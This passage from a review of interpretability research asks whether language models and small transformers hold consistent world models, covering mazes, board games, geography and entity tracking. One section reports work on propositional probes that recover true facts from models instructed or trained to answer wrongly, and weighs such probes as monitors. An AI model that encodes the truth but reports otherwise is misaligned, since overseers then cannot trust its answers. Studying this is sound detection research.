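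In the best networks, these probes were more than 90% accurate. Some of that accuracy is automatic because the outer walls are always there. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the reconstruction of the whole maze faithful, but their examples include missing and extra walls. A 6×6 maze has 60 possible walls between neighbouring cells. If the probes got 90% of these right and errors were independent, only about 0.2% of decoded mazes would be entirely correct.

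One of the main types of maze in the study has no loops and no unreachable cells, so it suits a legality test. A missing wall creates a loop, and an extra wall cuts the maze in two. A decoded maze with one wrong wall is therefore always illegal, whereas an Othello board with one wrong colour may well be legal. Each inner wall also has two probes, one for the cell on either side, and their outputs should agree. The study doesn't report either check.

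The network with the best probes reached the target in 99.2% of 6×6 mazes of this type, but only 84.0% of its paths respected the walls. On 7×7 mazes, larger than those it was mainly trained on, it reached the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of its paths were valid. Either a map with missing walls or an accurate map that the network doesn't always follow could explain the invalid paths. The study included no edits, so it couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The study describes the evidence that the network uses the map as suggestive but incomplete. A smaller network, trained only on corridors without forks, developed no clear linear map.

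### Adding and removing connections

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, made such edits in two networks called Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. They used sparse autoencoders because earlier attempts to edit mazes with linear probes had failed. In both networks, they found features that become active at the semicolon after a particular connection in the list. Terry has one feature per connection. Stan combines a specific feature with a general one used for all connections, which may explain why editing a single probe direction didn't work.

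They added a connection by raising its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the network then chose the right path for the changed maze.

Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, 35% of additions succeeded and every removal failed. But the failed removals are weak evidence about Stan's map, because those inputs listed more connections than Stan saw in training. Stan couldn't solve such mazes even without an edit, since it learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Removing a connection cleanly may also be harder because the input still names the two cells, and later layers can read them again.

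Adding a connection to a fully connected maze creates a loop, which none of the training mazes had. When the edit works, the network finds a path through the looped maze, much as Othello-GPT chose legal moves on unreachable boards. The network's map evidently consists of separate connections that can be combined in ways the maze generator never combines them.

### Coordinates on a small grid

The constraints on a grid are geometric. For example, a step east followed by a step west must lead back to the same place. In the 4×4 grids of Baumgartner and colleagues, random walks produced a much better map than shortest paths. A linear probe on the random-walk network explained about 93% of the variation in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.93).

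If the network visits all places equally often, this R² means a typical error of about 0.3 cells in each direction. That is good, but R² doesn't measure whether the 16 decoded places fall on 16 different cells. If the errors are normally distributed, about one place in eight would round to the wrong cell.

The shortest-path network gave nearly the same representation to places that mirror each other across the middle of the grid. This fits the earlier finding that the network kept relying on the list of past directions. Even after further training on prompts with random walks, it got only 42.2% of tasks right on 5×5 grids and 17.4% on 6×6 grids.

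### Boards that legal play can't reach

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* tested language models on 5,000 unreachable boards in noughts and crosses, a game small enough to list every board. The models proposed moves even on unreachable boards, although probes could tell these boards from legal ones. The probes did equally well before reinforcement learning, so the training didn't create the difference they detected.

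Reachable and unreachable boards differ largely in their piece counts. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the board, and 5,478 of them can occur in a game. Because players alternate, the player who starts must have as many pieces as the opponent or one more. Of the 14,205 unreachable boards, 13,637 (96%) break this rule. The other 568 have possible piece counts but contain, for instance, a completed line for both players. If the 5,000 test boards were a random sample, counting pieces alone would give an AUROC of about 0.98. A perfect score would also require other information, such as which lines are complete.

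The paper treats the result as illustrative, not as evidence about whether the models encode the rules, because nobody trained them to flag illegal boards. The models do use information about the board when choosing a move. When the researchers copied late-layer activations from a board with a different best move, the model switched to that move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the copy. A better test of the constraint would reward a model for rejecting boards with impossible piece counts, then check whether it also rejects the 568 whose counts are possible.

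## World geography in language models: a map or sorted word associations

General-purpose language models learn from ordinary text, which has no exact rules and no single world state behind it. The best-known map decoded from such models is of the Earth. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) decoded the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from Meta's Llama-2 models. They concluded that models like these have the "basic ingredients of a world model". Later work found much of the same geography in simple records of which words appear together.

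### Coordinates from a place name

Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on some of the names to predict latitude and longitude and tested them on the rest. The score was

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values)

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse than that.

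R² rose from 0.88 for the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, to 0.91 for the largest. For the year of death of historical figures, it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Nonlinear probes were barely better. The map was much poorer at a finer scale, with an R² of only 0.22 to 0.36 for places within New York City.

Some evidence also suggests that the models use this information. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed one neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values, the model changed the decade in which it placed a famous song, film or book. Switching off another neuron made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes there, though a model could know that Etna is in Europe without having a map.

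Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the main objection to their result, which is that the activations might contain only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A linear probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results, which would put every place at the centre of its country. In that case, the model would represent only which country a place is in, and the probe would supply the coordinates.

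### The same probes on word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors. Each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. For a name of several words, he averaged their vectors. No network processes the name, so the result is a baseline for what word associations alone can provide, much as networks with random weights provided a baseline for Othello.

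The static vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. How close a place name's vector was to those of many individual words varied with the place's location. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt", while names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

Averaging word vectors gives London in England and London in Ontario the same vector, so Barenholtz also tested entity vectors, where each Wikipedia article has its own fixed vector. The table compares entity vectors with Llama-2-7B and a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B, on places that have an entity vector.

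| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Word vectors (fastText) | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

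Entity vectors close most of the gap in R², but Llama-2-7B's median error is less than a third of theirs. Pythia-2.8B has about the same R² as the entity vectors but half their median error. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so two maps with the same R² can differ greatly in how well they place a typical city.

The entity vectors also have an advantage in this comparison, because they come with the right place already identified, while a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding can't show that language models have world models, not that they lack them. He tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B.

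### Why word associations contain a map

It may seem odd that word counts should contain coordinates at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical explanation. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. Common methods for making word vectors approximately compress a table with the entries

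Mᵢⱼ = log( Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) )

Each entry Mᵢⱼ is positive if words i and j appear together more often than they would by chance. The key assumption is that, for place names, Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the two places.

The main components of the resulting vectors are then waves across the map. The first vary slowly, for instance from low values in the west to high values in the east, and later ones add finer detail. A linear probe can approximate longitude by adding up a few of these waves. Karkada and colleagues prove this for evenly spaced points on a map without edges, and find similar slow waves for the 48 contiguous US states in word vectors and in a language model.

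The pattern doesn't depend on any particular pair of words. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two month names from the Wikipedia counts, and the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to produce it. The same should be true of places, since many words are associated with a region.

Word associations can therefore also form a map. If distances between places shape the word counts, the word vectors mirror those distances, which is a structural match of the kind philosophers of representation discuss. But only the part of Llama-2's accuracy that word vectors can't match is relevant as evidence of a *learned* world model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

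### What the country alone explains

Barenholtz also scored an imaginary predictor that knows each place's country and always answers with that country's average coordinates. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model tested, although it can't tell Seattle from Miami. (These figures and those below come from a slightly larger set of places than the table, on which Llama-2-7B scored 0.88 for both coordinates.)

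Only about 4% of the variation in latitude and 3% of the variation in longitude lies within countries, while Llama-2-7B's errors amount to 12% of the variation in each. Its root-mean-square error is about 1.7 times the typical north–south distance between a place and its country's average, and about twice the typical east–west distance. When Barenholtz removed all detail within countries by replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its country, R² rose from 0.88 for both coordinates to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

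Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's decoded positions and the true ones was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. This probably understates the within-country information in the model, because a probe trained on the whole world reduces its error most by placing countries correctly. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could predict and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They fell only to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed what static word vectors could predict, so most of the within-country information can't be recovered from those vectors, at least with a linear method.

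R² was at most 0.01 after he removed country membership, but even a perfect map would have scored only 0.04 for latitude, because only the variation within countries was left to explain.

Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States also suggest more detail than the world probe reveals. A probe trained only on US places reached an R² of 0.80 for Llama-2-7B, which implies a correlation of about 0.9. Much of this accuracy could come from knowing the state, just as much of the world probe's accuracy comes from knowing the country. Barenholtz did not test static vectors on the US data, so how well they would do is unknown.

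The same problem is more extreme for dates. The century of a person's death accounts for over 99% of the variation in year of death. Within centuries, no set of vectors ordered people meaningfully, and Llama-2-7B's median error was 95 years.

### Regions left out of training

If the activations contained a flat map, a probe trained on most of the world should also work on the rest. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and every probe failed. For Llama-2-7B, R² over all the left-out places was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude was 152°, though this is a harsh test because the Americas lie west of nearly every place in the probe's training data.

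Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. For the largest Llama-2 model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out, compared with 50% for random guesses. The probe tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout of the world and that the probe memorises how to convert it into coordinates.

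Features for larger regions or language groups could explain why the probe gets the direction right, but separate features for each country can't, because the probe would never have learned what the missing country's feature means. The failures are also ambiguous because the map may be curved. Karkada and colleagues describe the geography in these vectors as a curved sheet, and a linear probe fitted to one part of such a sheet will make errors elsewhere even if the sheet is accurate.

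Editing a city's location inside the model could provide better evidence. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) did this in two smaller language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. Pushing the activations towards a city's true coordinates made predictions of its country more accurate, and pushing them away made the predictions worse. But country and coordinates are so closely linked that the edit may only have changed which country the model associates with the city. A stronger test would be to move a city within its country and see whether the model names different neighbours.

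### What a consistency test would check

Suppose a probe decodes the longitudes of three English cities as follows.

| City | True longitude | Decoded longitude | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manchester | 2.2° W | 1.3° W | 60 km |
| Leeds | 1.5° W | 1.6° W | 7 km |
| Nottingham | 1.2° W | 1.9° W | 47 km |

Every error is less than a tenth of Llama-2-7B's median error. If all the places in the world dataset had errors of this size, R² for longitude would be above 0.999. Yet the probe reverses the west-to-east order of the three cities, placing Manchester, the westernmost, farthest east.

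The decoded map is wrong, but it isn't inconsistent. Any set of coordinates implies distances and directions that fit together, just as any decoded taxi position is a legal one. (A city in the middle of the ocean would be an exception.) An inconsistency can appear only between the coordinates and something decoded separately. One would therefore need other probes that take two places and predict their distance, their direction or whether they share a border. The outputs should then satisfy several conditions:

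- **Direction:** If Leeds is east of Manchester and Nottingham is east of Leeds, then Nottingham is east of Manchester, and Manchester isn't east of Nottingham.
- **Distance:** The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and going through C is never shorter. Four cities have six distances between them, and any five leave at most two possible values for the sixth.
- **Borders:** If France borders Spain, then Spain borders France, and the distance between their nearest points is zero.
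- **Agreement:** The distances and directions match those computed from the decoded coordinates.

Distances alone aren't enough, because a mirror image of England swaps east and west but keeps every distance the same. As with decoded boards and predicted moves, errors are the informative cases. If the direction probe also put Manchester east of Nottingham, that would suggest both probes read the same misplaced city.

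No one seems to have run this test on a language model's map of the world. The closest parallel is the decoded street map of Manhattan, where Beckmann and colleagues could also decode which intersection each turn leads to. Chen and colleagues did compare distances between countries in a model's activations with the real distances, and found an average rank correlation of about 0.2. Given a country and two others, the one that is nearer in reality was also nearer in the activations about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

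### Asking for a relation and its opposite

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested models' answers to questions about direction, distance and borders among 506 wards (small electoral districts) in and around English cities. Each question had an opposite, such as "Is X west of Y?" and "Is X east of Y?". Their consistency score is the share of pairs in which the model got both questions right.

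Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but had a consistency score of 25.7%. Qwen3-1.7B got 49.1% of questions and 0.3% of pairs right, presumably because it nearly always gave the same answer to both questions in a pair.

This score mixes consistency with accuracy, since a model with a perfectly coherent mirror-image map would get every east–west pair wrong and score zero on them. But one can roughly separate the two. If a is the share of all questions answered correctly and c the consistency score, and every answer is yes or no, then

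share of pairs with opposite answers = 1 − 2a + 2c

Llama-3.1-8B gave opposite answers in 41% of pairs, so in most pairs it gave the same answer to a question and its opposite. Random guessing would give opposite answers in 50% of pairs. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its share rose to 57%.

However, these answers are poor evidence about an internal map. Radouane and colleagues also put the coordinates, distances, bearings and a definition of "close" into the prompt. For the model that benefited most, average accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points and consistency by 3. Models that can't answer even with the facts in the prompt would fail this test whether or not they had a good map. The study also used linear probes to identify whether a question was about direction, distance, borders or a combination. For most models, the probes were almost perfect on randomly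 chosen questions, but the wording of a question already reveals its type. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights, and text about individual wards is scarce.

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations of similar models, using invented scenes instead of real places. The models had to combine relations such as "A is left of B", track a heading through a series of turns, or follow movements on a grid. Linear probes reached an R² of about 0.4 for relative positions and slightly more for grid coordinates, but recovered no information about headings. When models got a relation wrong, they often had one axis right and the other wrong.

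In the grid task, replacing middle-layer activations with those for another position moved the answers towards that position, so the models do use some of this information. But only 12–18% of the features that An and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders were shared between tasks, and they conclude that the models' spatial representations are fragmented. A model with no common map should show low overlap, but they trained the autoencoders at whichever layer suited each task best, and differences between layers may also have lowered the overlap. Made-up scenes also provide no direct evidence about a map of the Earth learned during training.

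### Adding cities to a known map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, came closer to testing whether different geographic relations depend on one map. He trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the compass direction from one to the other. Each city's name was an arbitrary number, so the transformers could not rely on word associations. For most tasks, a linear probe could still decode the cities' coordinates from the activations. A network trained on all seven tasks developed a recognisable world map.

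Park then trained this network further on questions about Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. A new city's distances to three known cities are generally enough to fix its position, and so its direction from everywhere else. A network that used the distances to place the city on its map should also be able to answer the other kinds of question about it.

Teaching the network about Atlantis through angles improved its answers on all the tasks, while teaching it through distances improved only its answers about distance. Adding distance questions to another task gave worse results than training on that task alone. When the network's training included distance questions, a probe trained on real cities misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much as without them.

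The network had one map that served all seven tasks for the cities it already knew, but learning a new city's distances did not reliably add that city to the map. The location of Atlantis did not cause this, because a network trained on Atlantis from the start placed the Atlantis cities as accurately as any others.

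## People, objects and relations described in a prompt

Park's network needed further training to learn about its invented cities. A language model can also learn new facts from its prompt, without changing its weights. If a prompt reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the model has to answer "Where does Alice live?" from the text, because its training doesn't determine the answer. The experimenter writes the text and so knows the true state exactly, as in a board game.

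### Beakers and text games

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li and colleagues (not the Othello researchers) decoded such states from two small language models, BART and T5. They first trained the models further on two kinds of text. An Alchemy text lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A TextWorld text is the transcript of a game in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up.

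Both models process the whole text in both directions before generating any output. The activations at the opening words "the third beaker has 2 green" can therefore reflect a later instruction to empty that beaker. For Alchemy, linear probes decode each beaker's final contents from the activations at those opening words. In the table, an object (or pair of objects) counts as correct only if every fact about it is correct.

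| Method | Alchemy: beakers | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: objects | TextWorld: whole states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Linear probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

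Whole-state accuracy is lower than per-item accuracy mostly because every item must be right for the state to count as correct. If errors were independent, T5's 75.5% accuracy on each of seven beakers would give 0.755⁷ ≈ 14% of whole states correct, almost exactly the measured figure. In TextWorld, 20 independent items at 96.9% would be enough to bring whole-state accuracy down to about 53%. The whole-state figures are still more informative, because baseline guessing gets more than four fifths of TextWorld objects right but hardly ever a complete state.

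If a beaker is unchanged, the words the probe reads already state its contents, so only the changed beakers test whether the model updates anything. For BART, the probe misjudged 13.3% of the unchanged beakers and 44.6% of the changed ones. Its overall error rate rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four.

Seven beakers can hold any combination of contents, so no decoded state is illegal, but liquid can't disappear unless it is drained. When the BART probe was wrong, it read the beaker as empty in 63% of cases and as unchanged in the rest. If it wrongly reads the receiving beaker as empty after a pour, the decoded state is missing liquid that nobody drained, and adding up the volumes would reveal the error. The tendency to read beakers as empty may also explain why BART's 7.6% is well below the 13% that independent errors would give. A probe that reads both beakers as empty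 after a pour gets one right and one wrong, which spreads the errors over many states instead of concentrating them in a few.

The room layouts decoded from TextWorld could also be checked for consistency. If the kitchen is east of the bedroom, the bedroom has to be west of the kitchen, so one could count how often the decoded facts are consistent in this way. The BART probe was much worse at the layout of rooms (11.8% errors) than at which object is in which container (1.2%), but these error rates don't show how often the decoded facts contradict each other.

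Some of the low scores are due to the probe. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final Alchemy state from the same activations, it got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. A decoder can do a good deal of computation itself, but this one got no whole states right with activations from a model with random weights.

They also combined activations from two texts. Both texts described the same beakers, but one ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. In the activations from the first text, they replaced those for the second beaker's description with the corresponding ones from the second text. The edited activations should represent both beakers as empty, so the model should avoid instructions that use either one. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions it wrote were possible with both beakers empty, compared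 with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. The figures for BART were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%. The models evidently use the information about each beaker in the activations, and an experimenter can combine beakers from different texts. It remained open whether a wrong state causes a wrong prediction.

### Who lives where

Probes that find "Alice", "Bob", "Laos" and "Peru" in the activations don't reveal who lives where. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, recover the pairing as well. They build on an earlier finding that the activations at a word are roughly a sum of two parts:

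activations = f(word) + b(k)

Here f depends on the word, and b(k) is a binding vector that depends on which person the word goes with. "Alice" and "Laos" have matching binding vectors, and so do "Bob" and "Peru".

To find the directions that carry this match, Feng and colleagues first destroyed it and then looked for ways to restore it:

1. Take a text about two people with one attribute each, and move the binding vectors to their midpoint. The model can no longer tell who goes with what, and gives the right answer a probability of about one half.
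2. Push the first name's activations in a direction x and its attribute's activations in a direction y. Push the other pair the opposite way.
3. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the right answers. The matrix of second derivatives, H = ∂²F/∂x∂y, shows which pairs of directions restore the link.
4. Keep the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120.

Separate linear probes then identify the names, countries, occupations and foods in a text. A simple rule assigns each attribute to the name whose activations best match the attribute's own along those 50 directions, producing a list of facts such as "Alice lives in Laos".

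Each test text described two people with three attributes each, so a full state had six facts. The model was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2. The table compares the decoded facts with the model's answers to questions about the text. Overlap is the number of facts that appear in both the decoded (or answered) list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either. For instance, swapping the two people's countries leaves four facts in common out of eight, an overlap of 0.5.

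| Text | All six answers right | All six decoded facts right | Overlap, answers | Overlap, decoded facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple English sentences | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, with "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, same instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
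| Spanish, same instruction | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes were trained only on the simple sentences, and much of their error on the other texts came from failing to recognise words. In Spanish, the food probe identified both foods correctly only 58% of the time, so at most 58% of the decoded states could be entirely correct, however good the pairing was.

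The last four rows are the most striking. The instruction to answer the opposite ruined the answers but barely changed the decoded facts, and the probes also recovered many facts from the model that had learned to answer Spanish questions wrongly. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often encode a faithful state and report it unfaithfully. That is a fair reading of these cases, but they are favourable ones, because a model that has to give the opposite answer, or avoid the right one, can use the right answer to do so. There is no such reason to expect a model to encode the truth when it makes an ordinary mistake.

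The third experiment, on gender stereotypes, studied something closer to an ordinary mistake. The texts stated the gender and occupation of two people, and the model's answers were more accurate when these fitted the stereotype. The pairings that the probes decoded were also more accurate in those cases, though the difference was smaller. Some of the bias therefore arises before the answer, when the model links people to occupations, and a monitor that relied on the decoded facts would have that bias too.

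The decoded facts can also be inconsistent with one another. In these texts each person has one country, but the rule attaches each attribute separately, so Alice may end up with both countries and Bob with none. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 directions with random ones, overlap on the simple sentences fell to 0.33, the same score that results from attaching all six attributes to one person. The real directions did much better, at least with two people. With three, the match no longer separated the second person from the third, although swapping their binding vectors still swapped their attributes.

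### Roles that names can be moved into

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied how models store and combine relations between people. They tested 11 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 600 million to 70 billion weights. The prompts covered 14 settings, including family trees, orderings such as age, networks in which one thing promotes or inhibits another, and groups of equivalent things. Each prompt stated two relations among three entities and asked about a relation that followed from them.

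Models with more than about ten billion weights answered reliably in most settings, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. Associations with familiar names therefore can't explain their success.

To find out how the models do this, Qin and colleagues spliced activations from different prompts, in what they call mosaic experiments. Take these two texts:

- Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol.
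- Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona.

The researchers ran the model on the first text but replaced its activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". If a model stores a relation as a tag on the later name, the activations at "Eve" contain something like "has mother Daisy". The edited model should then name Daisy as Eve's mother, but it named Alice.

The model also gave Carol as Eve's daughter. This is more surprising because the activations for the second statement still came from "Beth has daughter Carol". If the model had only put Eve's name into the first sentence, nothing would connect her to Carol. The result makes sense if the text as a whole sets up three roles (first woman, her daughter, her granddaughter) and the splice attached Eve's name to the middle one.

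Role and name seem to add up in the same way as the two parts in the work on propositional probes:

activations ≈ name part + role part

If so, subtracting a name's activations in one role from its activations in another should cancel the name and leave only the change of role. Qin and colleagues computed this difference from one pair of texts. Then, in a text with different names, they added it to one person's activations and subtracted it from another's. In most settings, the models then answered as if the two people had swapped roles.

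### Stored links or a common map

A model could give each new person a position in some internal space, as on a family tree. Carol's position would then already encode that she is two generations below Alice. Alternatively, the model could store only the stated links, from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol, and combine them when asked about Alice and Carol.

To decide between these, the experimenters used two texts that differ only in the first relation:

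- Alice has **daughter** Beth; Beth has daughter Carol.
- Alice has **mother** Beth; Beth has daughter Carol.

Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the first text and her sister in the second. The activations from the end of the second statement, up to and including Carol's name, were moved from the second text into the first. The words there are identical in both texts, so the activations can differ only through the effect of the earlier relation. If Carol's activations contain her place in the family, worked out from everything before, the model should call her Alice's sister. If they contain only her link to Beth, the model should combine it with the first text's link between Alice and Beth and call her Alice's granddaughter.

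The answers mostly fitted stored links, across models and settings. The exceptions were mainly in family trees, where answers shifted towards the second text and sometimes matched it closely. The activations at the relation words also contained some trace of the earlier relation. So models sometimes work out a combined relation in advance, and nobody yet knows why they do this for only some questions.

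Relations read off a map, such as the distances and directions between decoded cities, are automatically consistent with each other. With stored links, the model has to compute both "Alice is Carol's grandmother" and "Carol is Alice's granddaughter", and the two agree only if both computations are correct.

The experiments can't test whether the stored links are consistent with each other, because two links among three people never conflict. A test would need a third statement that closes the loop, such as "Carol has daughter Alice".

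### A false memory in one direction

The last experiment by Qin and colleagues produced answers that cannot all be true of one family tree. It relies on how attention retrieves information. Each earlier token supplies keys, which determine whether later tokens retrieve information from it, and values, which are the information they retrieve.

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that works with roles has to go through three steps:

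1. Find the role that belongs to the name "Beth".
2. Follow the link from that role to the mother's role.
3. Find the name that belongs to the mother's role.

The first step needs a key that depends on the name and a value that gives the role, and the third needs the reverse. Qin and colleagues checked this by averaging away information about names in parts of the memory. The models still answered correctly when that information remained only in the keys of the first half and the values of the second half, but failed with the opposite arrangement. Further pruning showed that a very small number of keys and values, spread over many layers, were enough for correct answers.

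They then changed one lookup in the unpruned memory for the text about Alice, Beth and Carol. They replaced the values that supply the name for Alice's role with the corresponding values from the text about Daisy, and left everything else unchanged.

| Question | Path | Before the edit | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is Alice's daughter? | "Alice" → first role → second role → name | Beth | Beth |
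| Who is Beth's mother? | "Beth" → second role → first role → name | Alice | Daisy |

Only the second path ends by looking up the name for the first role, so the edit changed only that answer. The edited model still outputs Beth as Alice's daughter but now outputs Daisy as Beth's mother, and these answers can't both be true if Beth has only one mother. By the same reasoning, the edited model should output Daisy as Carol's grandmother but still output Carol as Alice's granddaughter. Similar edits had predictable effects in the other settings and models.

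The storage format therefore doesn't enforce consistency. It resembles an office with one staff list sorted by name and another sorted by room. The lists agree if they are compiled from the same information, but changing one doesn't change the other. In an unedited model, the two lookups normally agree because both come from the same activations for the same text. The larger models answered correctly in most settings, and correct answers to a question and its inverse are always consistent.

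As with the unreachable boards in Othello, consistency in unedited runs doesn't show that anything in the model rules out impossible states. The false memory raises a further problem because the link between the two roles is intact after the edit. A probe that read only the roles should therefore find a consistent family, even though the model's answers contradict each other.

### Objects that disappear from every box

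Unedited models can contradict themselves for a similar reason. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then describe objects being added, removed or moved between boxes. Each text ends with an incomplete sentence, such as "Box 1 contains the", for the model to complete.

They trained linear probes on the activations at that final "the". In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model seems to gather the information it needs about one box once it reaches the question, without representing the complete state there. Low whole-state accuracy at that word would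 therefore be weak evidence of how well the model answers questions. Assembling a whole state would require asking about each box in a separate run.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used probes on the same kind of task in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. The probes identified an object's original location 54–87% of the time but its current location at most 29% of the time.

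Tang and colleagues found that when a text says "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model marks the jar as removed, which makes it less likely to name the jar later. Probes could read a mark at both the word "jar" and the box's number, but only erasing the mark at "jar" brought the jar back into the answers. The mark the model uses therefore applies to the jar in general, not specifically to the jar in Box 2.

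In the standard test, each object is in only one box, so this shortcut always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues identified cases where it should fail and wrote 300 new texts for each. The table shows how often the object wrongly disappeared.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
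| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Nobody could carry out the instruction in the first text, so it isn't obvious what a model should do with it. The second is a clear violation of transition consistency, because a pill that nobody touched disappears. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in about three quarters of those failures in both models. The larger model handled the third case almost perfectly, so some of these faults diminish with scale. Both models are fairly old, and the study has no results for the leading ones.

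Here the inconsistency follows from how the model stores the change. A record of "removed" that doesn't include the box can't distinguish two pills.

### When the decoded fact is right and the answer is wrong

Probes often find the right answer in a model's activations when the model gives a wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that this doesn't imply the model had the information and lost it on the way to the output.

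Their main task lists several pairs of items, adds distracting text and asks for the partner of one item. They tracked Pythia-1.4B, a small model, through its training, using saved copies that its developers had published. In one experiment with six pairs, probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97% over training, while the model's own accuracy reached 61%. At the end of training, the probe was right on 95% of the questions the model got wrong.

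But suppose a model chooses between answers A and B by picking the one with the higher score, and its scores are as follows.

| Right answer | Score for A | Score for B | Model's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −2 | A |
| B | 0 | −1 | A |

This model always chooses A. A probe that reads the right answer from the activations is correct on every one of the model's errors. But the scores also contain the right answer, since a score of −1 for B means that B is right. The model loses no information between the activations and the scores. It errs only because B's score is never high enough to win.

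The proper comparison is therefore between a decoder trained on the activations and one trained on the output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison for Pythia-1.4B, using new wording for the test questions. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the decoder trained on the final activations was right 14.0% of the time and the one trained on the output scores was right 18.1% of the time. A more sensitive measure, which accounts for the decoders' confidence, showed no detectable difference either.

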